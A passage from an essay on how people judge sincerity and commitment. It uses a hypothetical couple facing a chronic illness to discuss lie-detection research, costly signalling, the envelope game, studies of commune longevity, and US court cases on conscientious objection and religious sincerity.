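*Cues to deception* (2003), by DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues and found that many had only a weak connection with lying or no discernible one. On average, liars were more tense and less forthcoming, and they made a worse impression. Their stories were less compelling and contained fewer of the small imperfections and odd details found in ordinary accounts. Hartwig and Bond later concluded that judges fail to detect lies more because good cues are scarce than because they rely on bad ones. If that is right, teaching the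 sister what to look for would not make her much better at detecting lies.

Some investigators therefore ignore demeanour and analyse what a person says. One method, Criterion-Based Content Analysis, checks a statement for features thought to be typical of accounts of real experiences. Bond and DePaulo's 54 per cent figure is not evidence against this method, because they excluded judges who had such help. However, the method suits accounts of past events. A promise such as "I will stay with you whatever happens" does not describe an event, so it has no odd details for an analyst to find.

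Ben can more simply ask questions whose answers he can check. Suppose he asks Anna what she has done since the diagnosis, and she says she has arranged for them both to see the hospital's social worker on Thursday. He can ring the hospital to confirm this. If eight in ten sincere partners would have made such an appointment by now, and two in ten insincere ones (the numbers are invented), the appointment is four times as likely if Anna is sincere. Confirming it should raise Ben's confidence in her sincerity from 80 per cent to 94. Learning that about ten strangers believed Anna would have the same effect, but only if they had formed their impressions independently. An insincere Anna could also make the appointment, and it is much weaker evidence that she will keep her promise for the next thirty years than that she will keep it this month.

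### Frank's theory of emotional commitment

The economist Robert Frank thinks people show their feelings because they benefit when others can recognise them. Suppose Anna's love for Ben will keep her with him even at times when she would be better off leaving. Ben would be foolish to build his life around someone who will leave as soon as it suits her, so Anna gains a good deal if he can see that she is not such a person. On Frank's theory, emotions like love and guilt commit people to acts against their immediate interest, and people benefit from this because others can recognise the emotions and choose them as partners. This can only last if the signs are hard to fake. Otherwise impostors would get the same benefits, and people would stop relying on the signs.

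The signs have to be fairly good, though not perfect, to be useful. Suppose a trustworthy person gains 4 by going into business with another trustworthy person, nothing if her partner cheats, and 2 by working alone. She should take a partner only if the chance that he is trustworthy is above one half. If only 40 per cent of people are trustworthy, the odds that a stranger is trustworthy are two to three, so a trustworthy look has to be more than one and a half times as common among the trustworthy as among cheats before she should rely on it. The ratio of 1.15 from the lie-detection experiments would raise the chance only from 40 to 43 per cent, so she would work alone. A weaker sign would be enough if more people were trustworthy or if an honest partnership brought a larger gain.

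People might be better at reading dispositions than at detecting lies. Frank tested this in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a single game, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. The participants talked briefly face to face, knowing that the game would follow, and then predicted each other's choices. Their predictions were more accurate than chance.

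Announcing the game beforehand makes this a much better test, because anyone who plans to defect then has a reason to seem cooperative during the conversation. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar new studies, reanalysed the data from all the replications they knew of, and confirmed the original result.

Predicting better than chance is a modest achievement, and the judges in the lie-detection experiments managed it too. The chance rate also depends on how people behave. If seven in ten players cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right 70 per cent of the time without having noticed anything about the players. A predictor shows some insight only if the players she expects to cooperate do so more often than those she expects to defect.

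A prediction can also be correct for different reasons. The predictor may have seen a feeling that is hard to fake, as Frank's theory requires. She may instead have relied on something her partner said. Or the two may have got on so well that he decided to cooperate because of the conversation, in which case he had no fixed disposition for her to read and she helped produce the choice she predicted. This matters more for Frank's theory than for Ben, who would be glad if an evening's talk made Anna more likely to stay.

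### Higher stakes

Critics of these experiments object that the participants have little to lose. A student who lies about her opinions suffers no harm if nobody believes her, whereas Anna could lose her partner. Ekman's early work with Wallace Friesen concerned lies with high stakes and strong emotion, because strong feelings should be harder to hide.

The objection has some support. *Cues to deception* contains evidence that the signs of lying are clearer when speakers are motivated to succeed, especially when the motive concerns their identity rather than money. In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were motivated, but the difference disappeared when they compared separate studies of motivated and unmotivated speakers.

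They also found that speakers who want to be believed look less honest. Judges believed 57 per cent of all statements, true and false, from unmotivated speakers and 53 per cent from motivated ones. On silent video the figures were 54 and 47 per cent, but motivation made no difference to how truthful people sounded. Anna was frightened on the night of the diagnosis and badly wanted Ben to believe her. She may have looked dishonest for that reason alone, and the cousin may doubt her only because of how she looked.

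### What a perfect judge could not see

In a lie-detection experiment, the speaker knows as she speaks whether her statement is false. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose soon after the conversation and know the possible payoffs. Anna has made a promise for the rest of Ben's life, and neither of them knows what keeping it will require. Even if she is sincere tonight, her resolve may not last.

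Wittgenstein calls it nonsense to say that only Anna can know what she intends, and wrong to say that only she can know what she will do, because the prediction contained in her statement of intention need not come true and someone else may know better what will happen. If the sister can recognise a loving look, she has learnt something about Anna's present feelings. To predict the next ten years, she would also have to know how those feelings hold up under hardship, and neither the lie-detection experiments nor the prediction games followed anyone for long enough to find out.

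To test whether face, voice and wording reveal commitment, psychologists could film couples making promises, ask judges to predict who will stay, and check thirty years later. But many of the couples would face only mild difficulties, so the outcome would show little about how committed they were.

A judge who never mistook a lie for the truth would have the same difficulty with Anna. She could sincerely say "whatever happens" under any of the sister's three hypotheses, because even if her commitment has a limit, she may never have thought of it. She would not be lying, so her face and voice need not reveal the limit. Some theorists think that people deceive themselves partly because a person who believes her own story has fewer signs of lying to suppress. If the perfect judge told the sister that Anna was sincere, and sincerity was equally likely under all three hypotheses, the sister's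 probabilities for them would not change.

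## What sacrifice and refusal to calculate reveal

Some weeks after the diagnosis, Anna turns down the post abroad. Ben's sister, who could learn little from Anna's face, now has an act to interpret, and most people would trust it more than anything Anna could say. Economists and biologists explain this with the theory of costly signals, which are acts that show a hidden trait because they would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked it. The strength of the evidence depends on who else would have made the same sacrifice, so a modest sacrifice can be better evidence than a large one.

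### When a sacrifice separates

Suppose that committed partners mean to stay for good and uncommitted partners mean to stay while it is easy. Let *B* be what a partner gains from an act that wins Ben's trust, and *C* what the act costs her. The gain includes anything she cares about, so an unselfish partner counts Ben's comfort as part of it. The act separates the two kinds of partner if

$$B_{\text{committed}} > C_{\text{committed}} \quad \text{and} \quad B_{\text{uncommitted}} < C_{\text{uncommitted}}$$

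When both inequalities hold, only committed partners perform the act. Everyone performs an act that requires too little sacrifice, so Ben learns nothing from it. If the act requires too much, nobody performs it, and he would be wrong to hold its absence against Anna.

*Cooperating to show that you care* describes two ways both inequalities can hold. Honest signallers may lose less from the same act, as a good fighter is less likely than a poor one to get hurt in a fight. Or they may gain more from it, as a hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, which is why begging can show hunger.

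Anna's case resembles the chick's. The post is worth the same to her whether or not she is committed, but if she is committed, she will enjoy Ben's trust for much longer. Suppose that the post is worth 20 to her and each year with a partner who trusts her is worth 3 (the numbers are invented). By turning the post down, she gains 60 if she expects to stay with Ben for twenty years, but only 6 if she expects to leave after two. She therefore turns it down only if she is committed. She would turn down a post worth 5 and accept one worth 80 whether or not she was committed.

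Ben therefore has to know roughly what the post was worth to Anna, which may be very different from its salary. If she already thought the work was dull, she gave up little. *Cooperating to show that you care* also distinguishes signals of intent from signals of ability, such as philanthropy that shows how rich the giver is. If Anna casually turns down a good post, she may mainly be showing that she can easily find another.

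Real partners differ in how much they value a job and how long they expect to stay, so no sacrifice perfectly separates the committed from the uncommitted. If nine in ten committed partners and three in ten uncommitted ones would have turned the job down, the refusal is three times as likely from a committed partner. Ben's confidence should then rise from 80 per cent to about 92, a good deal more than it would if he only heard "I really mean it".

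The sacrifice does not have to do Ben any good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and others then decide whether to trust them. A contribution wins trust if it is a good enough sign that the contributor will bear costs later. This does not depend on the benefit the contribution creates, so even a useless contribution would work. The model also implies that when loyalty is in doubt, observers may demand costly displays even from people who claim to have a good excuse. By this logic, Ben could want Anna to refuse the post abroad even if he would have been happy to move with her. Her refusal would reassure him but leave them both worse off.

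A sacrifice also shows how strong Anna's motive is, but not which motive it is. Even if she lied when she told Ben that she was giving up the post gladly, her refusal is good evidence that she is resolved to stay. It is no evidence that she is glad, and if anything, the more she gave up, the more likely she is to resent it. As with her hospital visits, her motive could also be pride or dread of her mother's contempt, since avoiding twenty years of that contempt may also be worth more to her than a job. Ben may not care which motive it is for the next year or two, but he will if her mother dies, because a motive that depended on her mother may no longer give Anna a reason to stay.

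Some sacrifices do narrow down the possible motives. Suppose Anna turns down the job but tells everyone the offer fell through, so that Ben won't feel guilty. Two years later, his sister finds the offer letter. Anna could not have been trying to impress her mother or win Ben's trust, because she hid the sacrifice from both of them. Her lie is better evidence of her devotion to Ben than an honest announcement would have been. But nobody can send this signal deliberately, because arranging for someone to find the letter would be a way of seeking credit.

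### The envelope game

People also judge a sacrifice by how the person decided to make it. Anna might have turned the post down on the day the offer came, without asking about the salary. Or she might have asked for the figures, spent a week weighing them against her life at home, and then turned it down. Many people would trust the quick refusal more. This is odd, because after a week of weighing the offer she would have known exactly what she was giving up.

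Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this preference with a model they call the envelope game. Their everyday example is a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, as against one who first asks how many pages it has. The game has two players, who can be Anna and Ben here, and each round goes as follows:

1. Chance decides how much Anna would gain by letting Ben down this time, and a note in a sealed envelope records the amount. The temptation is low with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and high with probability 1 − *p*.
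2. Anna chooses whether to open the envelope.
3. She cooperates or defects. She can make this depend on the size of the temptation only if she has looked.
4. Ben, who has seen whether she looked and whether she cooperated, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

If Anna cooperates, she receives *a* and Ben receives *b*, both positive. If she defects, she receives *c*<sub>l</sub> when the temptation is low and *c*<sub>h</sub> when it is high, and Ben receives *d*, which is negative. Hoffman and colleagues assume that *c*<sub>h</sub> > *c*<sub>l</sub> > *a*, so Anna always does better in the current round by defecting. They also assume that

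$$pb + (1-p)d < 0$$

A partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low does Ben more harm than good, so he would rather be alone.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In one equilibrium Anna cooperates without looking, and Ben ends the relationship if she ever looks. This requires that

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \geq p\,c_l + (1-p)\,c_h$$

The left side is what the relationship is worth to Anna if it goes well, because it lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average and she receives *a* in each. The right side is the average temptation, which is what she gains on average if she looks and then defects. Once she looks, Ben will leave no matter what she does next, so she might as well defect. She should keep the envelope shut if the relationship is worth at least as much as the average temptation.

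In another equilibrium Anna looks and cooperates anyway, and Ben leaves only if she defects. The condition for this is stricter:

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \geq c_h$$

If Anna looks, she knows the size of each temptation when she chooses, so the relationship has to be worth more to her than the largest temptation for her to be a reliable partner. When it is worth more than the average temptation but less than the largest, she can be reliable only if she does not look.

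In one case in that range, *a* and *b* are 1 and *w* is 0.9, so the relationship is worth 10 to Anna. The temptation is 30 in one round out of ten and 2 in the rest, which averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8. If Anna never looks, she has no reason to defect, because she would give up 10 for an average of 4.8. If she looks, she will defect when the temptation is 30. If Ben loses 12 when that happens, he loses an average of 0.3 per round with a partner who looks (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3), so he is right to leave her.

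Now suppose Ben's illness makes the high temptation come up in four rounds out of ten. The average temptation rises to 13.2, which is more than the relationship is worth, so Anna should defect even if she does not look.

| Case | Value of the relationship | Average temptation | Highest temptation | Ways Anna can be reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temptation rare | 10 | 4.8 | 30 | Only without looking |
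| High temptation common | 10 | 13.2 | 30 | None |
| High temptation rare and only 8 | 10 | 2.6 | 8 | With or without looking |

In the third case, Ben need not mind if Anna looks, because nothing she could find would tempt her to defect. Whatever the values, there is also an equilibrium in which Anna always defects and Ben always leaves, so the conditions show when trust is possible but do not guarantee it.

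People don't have to do these calculations to end up cooperating without looking. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that started with random strategies, and let successful ones spread through learning or evolution. Where the conditions held, many of these populations settled on cooperating without looking. The players in such a population might only feel that looking is wrong, as many people feel it is wrong for a fiancé to suggest a prenuptial agreement.

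A partner who cooperates without looking, as in the second row of the table, ignores each day's temptation, but her strategy still depends on how often large temptations come up. Hoffman and colleagues infer that people fall out of love after a permanent change in their prospects, such as unexpected success, and not after a single temptation. Such a commitment is conditional in Ben's sense, and its condition may never have been tested. A chronic illness is a permanent change, so the years before the diagnosis, when Anna never weighed the burdens of living with him, are weaker evidence than they seem. Ben should give more weight to what she has refused to calculate since.

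### A single round

The repeated game has an awkward feature, which Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, point out. Its equilibrium requires an Anna who has once looked to defect ever after, even when the temptation is low, and a real person would probably go on cooperating whenever it was easy. Their one-shot version does not need this assumption. Anna looks or does not look, Ben sees which, and he then decides whether to walk away, which leaves both of them with nothing. Only if he stays does Anna choose between cooperating and defecting. When the temptation is low, she now does better by cooperating (*c*<sub>l</sub> < *a* < *c*<sub>h</sub>). She cooperates without looking, and Ben stays, if

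$$\frac{c_h - a}{c_h - c_l} \leq p < \frac{-d_h}{b - d_h}$$

where *d*<sub>h</sub> is what Ben receives if she defects under high temptation. The left-hand inequality says that low temptation is common enough for an Anna who has not looked to prefer cooperating. The right-hand one says that it is not so common that Ben would accept an Anna who looks.

In the simulations, *a* and *b* were 4, *c*<sub>l</sub> was 1, *c*<sub>h</sub> was 5 and *d*<sub>h</sub> was −10, so *p* had to lie between 0.25 and about 0.71. At *p* = 0.4, an Anna who has not looked expects 3.4 from defecting and 4 from cooperating, so she cooperates. Ben would lose 4.4 on average with an Anna who looked, so he accepts her only if she hasn't. The simulated players soon learned to cooperate without looking. At *p* = 0.1, most players in Ben's role walked away. At *p* = 0.8, they accepted partners who looked and who cooperated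 about 80 per cent of the time. Making temptation rarer can therefore reduce cooperation, because Ben becomes willing to accept a partner who looks.

Hilbe and colleagues also found that cooperating without looking is most likely when defection is most tempting at the same times that it most hurts the other player. This fits a progressive illness quite well, because Anna will most want to leave in the years when Ben most needs her.

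Robert Frank's theory requires that love be hard to fake, whereas the envelope models assume only that nobody can look without being noticed. Hoffman and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that people who deliberate respond more slowly, have wider pupils and a faster heartbeat, and ask questions. Those signs may be enough to catch a colleague who is wondering about the number of pages, but they would not catch Anna if she rang the recruiter from her car.

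A lifelong promise also differs from the game in a way that neither model covers. In the game, Anna can leave the envelope shut until she has acted. When she makes the promise, she can choose not to ask what she will give up by staying with Ben, but by the third year she will know from experience. Any job offer she receives, for example, will state the salary. Ben needs a partner who does not weigh such things against him even when she knows them, and Anna's ignorance on the night of the promise is only indirect evidence that she will be that partner.

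This also bears on the evening when Anna packed a bag and then unpacked it. In the terms of the game, she had opened the envelope, which should worry Ben if that is all he knows. But a player with the payoffs in the first row of the table leaves after seeing a temptation of 30. If Anna saw one that large and stayed, staying with Ben is worth more to her than those payoffs imply. An observer who knows what she saw, and that she stayed, therefore has better evidence of her commitment than they would have if she had never looked.

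### Are people who look more selfish?

In *To know or not to know?*, Capraro and Kuilder (2015) tested whether observers distrust people who check the payoffs before choosing, and whether that distrust is justified. They recruited 1,088 people through an online labour market. Decision makers chose between a fair option, which gave them and a stranger 20 cents each, and a selfish one, which gave them 30 cents and the stranger 10. Some knew these amounts from the start. Others knew only that one option was fair and that the other favoured them at the stranger's expense, but they could ask to see the amounts before choosing. Third parties earned 20 cents for correctly guessing what a decision maker had done.

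The observers expected 73.8 per cent of those who looked to choose selfishly, but only 50.9 per cent did. People who looked were no more selfish than people who had received the amounts without asking, and possibly a little less so. The observers guessed accurately in every other condition, so they misjudged people who looked in particular rather than being cynical about strangers in general.

About nine in ten of those who could look did so, many perhaps out of curiosity, which helps explain why looking predicted so little. The stranger also could not walk away, so a decision maker had nothing to gain by leaving the amounts unseen. The experiment therefore tests whether looking goes with selfishness when nobody has a reason not to look, which is not quite the situation in the envelope game.

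The first version of the paper reported only this experiment, and its subtitle said that looking signals selfish behaviour but does not actually mean it. In a later version, Capraro and Kuilder added two experiments with a different measure, asking people how far they try to find out the exact consequences before deciding in everyday conflicts between their own interest and someone else's. In a group of 213, people who said they did this more gave less of a 10-cent sum to a stranger. In a group of 161, people who said they did it more were also less likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Even in the first group, the answers accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in giving.

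So selfishness was associated with a self-reported habit of looking, but not with actually looking. Capraro and Kuilder suggest that people who looked felt slightly guilty and made up for it by choosing fairly, but they admit that this is a conjecture and that the first experiment may have missed a real effect. The questionnaire may also have measured something besides looking, since somebody who tells a researcher that he always checks what a favour will require of him is perhaps also admitting that he is careful about doing favours.

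In the two later experiments, 54 and 42 per cent of observers expected more generosity from someone who seldom looked than from someone who looked a lot, but 26 and 24 per cent expected less. That quarter may have had good reason. If Anna questions the neurologist for an hour about the next ten years, she may be working out whether she can bear it, or planning where the bed will go. Hoffman and colleagues say that voters want politicians to weigh the costs of a war to the country, not its effect on their own chances of re-election. Ben can likewise listen for whether Anna asks what the illness will do to him or to her. A good partner will need to ask some of both, for example to know when to hire a nurse.

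*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that further support the theory. In one, participants could help someone with or without first finding out the exact cost. In the other, they could decide quickly or slowly. Participants were more likely to help without calculating when other people could see how they decided. Those who did so both seemed and proved more trustworthy than those who calculated before helping. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people do not avoid calculation merely to save mental effort.

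The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Capraro and Kuilder tested whether people who looked at the payoffs then made the selfish choice. Jordan and colleagues compared people who had all helped, and tested which of them would honour someone's trust afterwards. This second question is closer to Ben's, because Anna has already turned the post down and he wants to know what he can infer from how she did it.

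Their finding about observation, however, means that a refusal to calculate is weaker evidence of commitment when someone is watching. Suppose that in private six in ten committed partners and three in ten uncommitted ones would turn down a job without asking about the salary, and that with Ben in the room the figures are eight in ten and six in ten (again, the numbers are invented). In private, the refusal is twice as likely from a committed partner, and Ben's confidence should rise from 80 per cent to 89. In his presence, it is only a third more likely, and his confidence should rise to 84. Anna's unguarded habits, such as whether she keeps count of whose turn it is to get up at night, are therefore more useful to him than her reply to a job offer made in front of him.

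Anna could be a reliable partner even if her reason for not calculating is to win trust. In the envelope game, she cooperates because it benefits her, and it will keep benefiting her while the conditions hold. But like Jaspers's suspect martyrs, she has a further purpose, and she would have no reason to keep the envelope shut if she were sure nobody could find out. Hoffman and colleagues think someone may instead attend only to the good of others and be trusted for it, without aiming to be trusted. Their theory explains why such people might exist, but not how Ben could recognise one.

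### Communes and displays of belief

Couples are hard to study over decades, but historians know when many communes began and ended. A commune has a version of Ben's problem, because each member benefits when the others work hard but could take it easy. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, including their rituals and the restrictions they placed on members, such as giving up alcohol or private property. If such demands deter people who would not do their share of the work, communes that demanded more should have lasted longer.

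The results supported the theory only in part. Religious communes that required more sacrifice tended to last longer, but secular ones did not. If sacrifice alone kept out the half-hearted, a secular ban on alcohol should have worked as well as a religious one. The anthropologist William Irons had proposed that religious ritual is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment to a group. *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, whose title refers to a Christian sect that holds property in common, examines how people manage to accept the short-term sacrifices such rituals require. Part of the answer is probably that someone who believes God has commanded a fast loses less by fasting than an unbeliever would, just as the good fighter loses less by fighting. In a secular commune, committed and uncommitted members may have missed alcohol about equally.

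*Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, a study of 454 modern American communes by Bader, Mencken and Parker, found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once it controlled for other factors. A commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did make a difference. Earlier studies had mostly compared religious and secular communes without such controls, and may have credited religion with the effects of size or property. But Bader and colleagues did not test the strictness of a commune's demands, so their result does not refute the claim that strict religious communes outlast lax ones.

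The finding about land suggests another difficulty. Members who have put their savings into a farm may stay because they would lose the money by leaving, even if they care little for the community. Strict demands can keep people in the same way, if members who gave up a trade or quarrelled with their families have nothing to go back to. Such demands can also make members more committed, because people who have given up a lot for something would like to think it was worth it. Records of how long communes lasted cannot show which of these happened. The same doubt applies to Anna. Refusing the post may have shown that she was committed, made her more so, or left her without an alternative. Ben can rely on her somewhat more in any of these cases, but only in the first has he learned anything about what she intended when she made her promise.

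The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that people who learn from others can be misled, because a speaker may profit by spreading a belief he does not hold. His 2009 paper *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* argues that learners therefore look for "credibility-enhancing displays", acts that a person would be unlikely to perform unless he held the belief he professes. For example, someone who says that a mushroom is safe can eat one, which would seem dangerous to him only if he thought it was poisonous.

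A display of this kind can therefore be convincing without being a sacrifice. Suppose Anna puts her savings into a ground-floor house with wide doors, and could not easily get the money back if she left Ben. She loses little by buying it if she is sure she will still be living with him in ten years, but the purchase would be foolish if she expected to leave. Buying the house is good evidence that she believes she will stay, but her belief could be wrong. The man who ate the mushroom likewise showed only that he thought it was safe, and people sometimes die from eating mushrooms they were sure were safe.

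### Sincere people pay too

A self-deceived Anna, who believes in a resolve she does not have, would also buy the house and turn down the post. People act on what they expect to gain, and she expects twenty years of Ben's trust just as the committed Anna does. The inequality that keeps uncommitted partners from making the sacrifice works only if they know they are uncommitted. Costly signals can thus expose liars, which the observers of strangers' faces could hardly do, but they protect much less against self-deception. Anna's refusal also cannot raise the ceiling on the sister's confidence that the commitment is unconditional, because an Anna whose commitment has a distant limit would turn down the post too.

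Fanatics make sacrifices more readily than anyone because they value serving their cause above almost anything they could give up. A very large sacrifice may therefore be as good a sign of fanaticism as of love. Fanatics also refuse to calculate. Hoffman and colleagues describe taboos against even considering certain exchanges, such as selling a child or betraying a country, and suggest that people who keep these taboos win trust. They add that such a refusal can harm others. If their model explains the opposition to euthanasia, for example, those who advocate a ban benefit while society is worse off. Similarly, if Anna would not even consider leaving Ben, however he behaved, she would earn his complete trust, but some of the harm would fall on their daughter.

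The evidence from a sacrifice can also become outdated. When Anna turned down the post, she expected each year with Ben to be worth 3 to her. If nursing him turns that into a loss of 2 a year, the 20 she gave up is gone whether she stays or leaves, so it gives her no reason to stay. She may feel that leaving now would make the sacrifice pointless, and might stay for a while because of that. But Ben learned from her refusal only what she expected that autumn, before she had nursed anyone.

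Small continuing sacrifices do less than a single large one to deter an uncommitted partner at the outset, but they can show whether Anna's resolve has since worn away, which the large one cannot. If Anna gives up something worth 2 every year and still gains 3 from Ben's trust, an uncommitted partner would also gain by doing the same for as long as she meant to stay, so the first years of it prove little. If Anna later stops getting up at night, Ben will notice within the week, though by then he may have given up his place in the care home.

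## How courts and asylum authorities judge sincerity

When a man says that his conscience forbids him to fight, the members of a draft board must decide from a file and an interview whether he means it. They don't know him, and they have less time than Ben, who can put off making up his mind about Anna and change it later. Officials who deal with religious prisoners and refugees have much the same task, and the claimants usually have a lot to gain by seeming sincere.

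### The case of Philip Witmer

In the 1950s, American law excused from combat anyone whose "religious training and belief" made him conscientiously opposed to "participation in war in any form". Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory, claimed this exemption in January 1951, during the Korean War. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Witmer v. United States* (1955) records what he told the authorities and when.

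Witmer first asked for an exemption as a farmer. He was cultivating part of his father's land and promised to raise production and "contribute a satisfactory amount for the war effort". Nobody had worked the farm for 23 years, apart from a few acres that fed the family. In the same papers he claimed to be a conscientious objector who had to stay neutral in the "combats of this world". He wrote "Does not apply" beside the question of whether he was a minister. He also answered no when asked if he had ever publicly expressed his objection, though he said he told people how God would end all wars.

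Witmer's local board turned down both claims on 21 February. Eight days later he said he would appeal, and asked for an exemption as a minister of the gospel. Within another week he had left the hat factory. In March he gave the board an affidavit from a local officer of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who said that Witmer had often preached, but the board was not persuaded.

The FBI then investigated him and apparently found nothing unfavourable. Its report included statements that he seemed "very religious and very sincere". Witmer told a Department of Justice hearing officer that he could not accept even non-combatant service. He argued that a boy who makes snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them. The officer recommended exempting him. The Department overruled the officer because of Witmer's inconsistent statements and his offer to help the war effort, and the Appeal Board denied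 the exemption. Witmer refused to join the army, and a court convicted him.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, with two justices dissenting. It called sincerity "purely a subjective question" and said that outward facts matter only as evidence of it. Nobody had found Witmer shifty or evasive, so the Court looked at what he had said and done. It held that the Board could reasonably doubt his third claim after he had abandoned the first two.

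Some of this evidence is weak. A sincere objector has good reason to try every exemption that might keep him out of a war, so the number of claims proves little. The claim to be a minister proves even less, because Jehovah's Witnesses hold that all of them are ministers, as the Court acknowledged in a footnote. The claim about the farm does suggest that Witmer would stretch the truth to avoid the army. But he could have exaggerated about the farm and still believed that war was wrong, just as Anna lied about giving up her post gladly and was still resolved to stay.

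His offer to help the war effort is worse for him because it conflicts with the belief itself. Suppose one in ten sincere objectors and four in ten insincere ones would have made such an offer (the numbers are invented). A board that had thought him equally likely to be sincere or insincere should then have put the chance that he was sincere at 20 per cent. Even so, he may not have thought about snowballs until somebody asked him about non-combatant service.

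Witmer's best evidence of sincerity was his refusal to join the army, which exposed him to prosecution. Prosecution would have been worse than service for someone who merely disliked the idea of army life, though perhaps not for someone afraid of dying in Korea. The refusal came too late to help him, because the Court considered only the facts that the Appeal Board had before it.

The Court also never decided that Witmer was insincere. It could overturn the Board's decision only if the decision had "no basis in fact", and the Board could choose between two inferences if the evidence allowed both. In 1965 the Court repeated that such decisions are final "even though they may be erroneous".

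### Separating sincerity from truth

The Court made that remark in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), which concerned three objectors with unorthodox beliefs. Daniel Seeger preferred to leave open whether God exists, and described his faith as a devotion to goodness for its own sake. The Court ruled that a sincere belief qualified if it had the same place in the objector's life as belief in God has in an orthodox believer's. A board had to decide whether he sincerely held the belief, without considering whether it was true.

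This distinction goes back to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballard* (1944), in which leaders of the "I Am" movement were accused of using the mail to defraud people. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Ballard*, the movement centred on Guy Ballard, who believed he was a divine messenger able to heal incurable illnesses. The trial judge told the jury to consider only whether the defendants sincerely held their beliefs, and the Supreme Court agreed that a jury could not decide whether religious beliefs were true. Courts still apply this rule. A 2025 opinion in James Huntsman's suit against the Mormon church quoted the Supreme Court's statement that even beliefs that seem preposterous may not be put on trial.

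Justice Robert Jackson dissented in *Ballard* because he thought jurors could not separate whether a belief is true from whether the defendant sincerely holds it. A juror who finds a belief absurd will struggle to accept that an intelligent defendant holds it. Chapman (2017), in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, replies that courts can judge sincerity as they judge any other state of mind, by the ordinary rules of evidence, as long as they never infer insincerity from a belief's implausibility. This rule may exclude some useful evidence, but many beliefs seem implausible to jurors only because they are unfamiliar.

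Judges sometimes fail to separate whether a belief is sincere from whether it is orthodox. *Sincerity, Religious Questions, and the Accommodation Claims of Muslim Prisoners* (Mohammadi, 2020) describes district courts that used Islamic doctrine to dismiss prisoners' claims. A sincere prisoner may then lose because his understanding of Islam is unusual.

An objector's opposition to war also had to cover every war, which raises the same difficulty as Anna's "whatever happens". On the day it decided Witmer's case, the Supreme Court also ruled on Anthony Sicurella, another Jehovah's Witness, whose sincerity the government admitted. He was willing to fight for his faith if God commanded it. The Court held that he still qualified as an objector, because Congress meant real wars between nations. The Court therefore disregarded an exception to Sicurella's commitment that would probably never arise,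 which is sensible if the aim is to decide who can be drafted.

### The evidence used in hearings

In *Questioning Sincerity*, Adams and Barmore (2014) argue that courts can test sincerity without judging religious doctrine. If someone claims a religious objection to eating broccoli but knowingly eats it every week, a court can notice the contradiction without asking whether broccoli is sinful. They collect cases to show which outward evidence courts have used.

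Courts and asylum authorities give most weight to a motive to lie, particularly when the belief appeared only after it became useful. One appeals court doubted a prisoner whose first request for racially segregated housing, made on religious grounds, came during racial disturbances at the prison. Timing helps catch opportunists, but it also counts against people whom a crisis has forced to think. Many men never ask themselves whether they could kill until the army calls them. Seeger first claimed exemption as a conscientious objector four years after his draft board classified him as available for service, and the authorities still accepted that he was sincere.

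People's actions before they had anything to gain are better evidence, because a fraud would have had no reason to pretend then. The owners of the Hobby Lobby shops, who objected to paying for some contraceptives, closed on Sundays and lost millions in sales each year. But relying on such evidence disadvantages recent converts and people who keep their beliefs to themselves. The Supreme Court counted it against Witmer that he offered no evidence of having expressed his objection earlier.

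A claimant may also suffer for a belief while the dispute goes on. Adams and Barmore mention a prisoner who endured more than three and a half years of medical confinement for what he said were the tenets of his religion. As the theory of costly signals predicts, this is strong evidence that he was not casually pretending. It is weaker evidence that he was not feuding with the prison, since a feud can also make a man stubborn. A court that insists on such proof makes sincere people endure hardship before they can get relief from it.

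Courts also compare what claimants profess with what they do. One court found that a Jewish man's objection to appearing on the Sabbath was insincere because he worked on Saturdays. But someone who breaks the rules of his religion may still believe in them and be ashamed of himself. Peter believed in Jesus, for example, but bystanders who heard his denial would have had strong evidence that he didn't.

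Inconsistent statements are no easier to interpret. John Ramirez, who was awaiting execution in Texas, said in a 2020 complaint that his pastor "need not touch him" in the execution chamber. He later asked for the pastor to lay hands on him there and said the earlier complaint was inaccurate. Wang (2023), in *Religion as Disobedience*, thinks it would be hard to find a more glaring inconsistency or a clearer ulterior motive, since the dispute delayed the execution. Eight Supreme Court justices nevertheless found ample evidence that Ramirez was sincere, and only Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed. Witmer had lost on similar evidence, but the Court deferred to the draft board in his case and weighed the evidence itself in Ramirez's.

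Witnesses can describe what a claimant does more reliably than why he does it. Brady (2011), in *Religious Sincerity and Imperfection*, imagines two prisoners, Saul and Ananias, who join the same church. Saul comes to believe, while Ananias only likes the company and attends a single service, so they are easy to tell apart. If Ananias had come every week for the company, the chaplain could have honestly testified that both men were devout. A believer who prays alone in his cell would have no such witness.

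Finally, judges watch how claimants behave under questioning. Adams and Barmore count this among the courts' strengths, but demeanour is probably the weakest evidence of all, because people are poor at detecting lies from it.

### Converts who seek asylum

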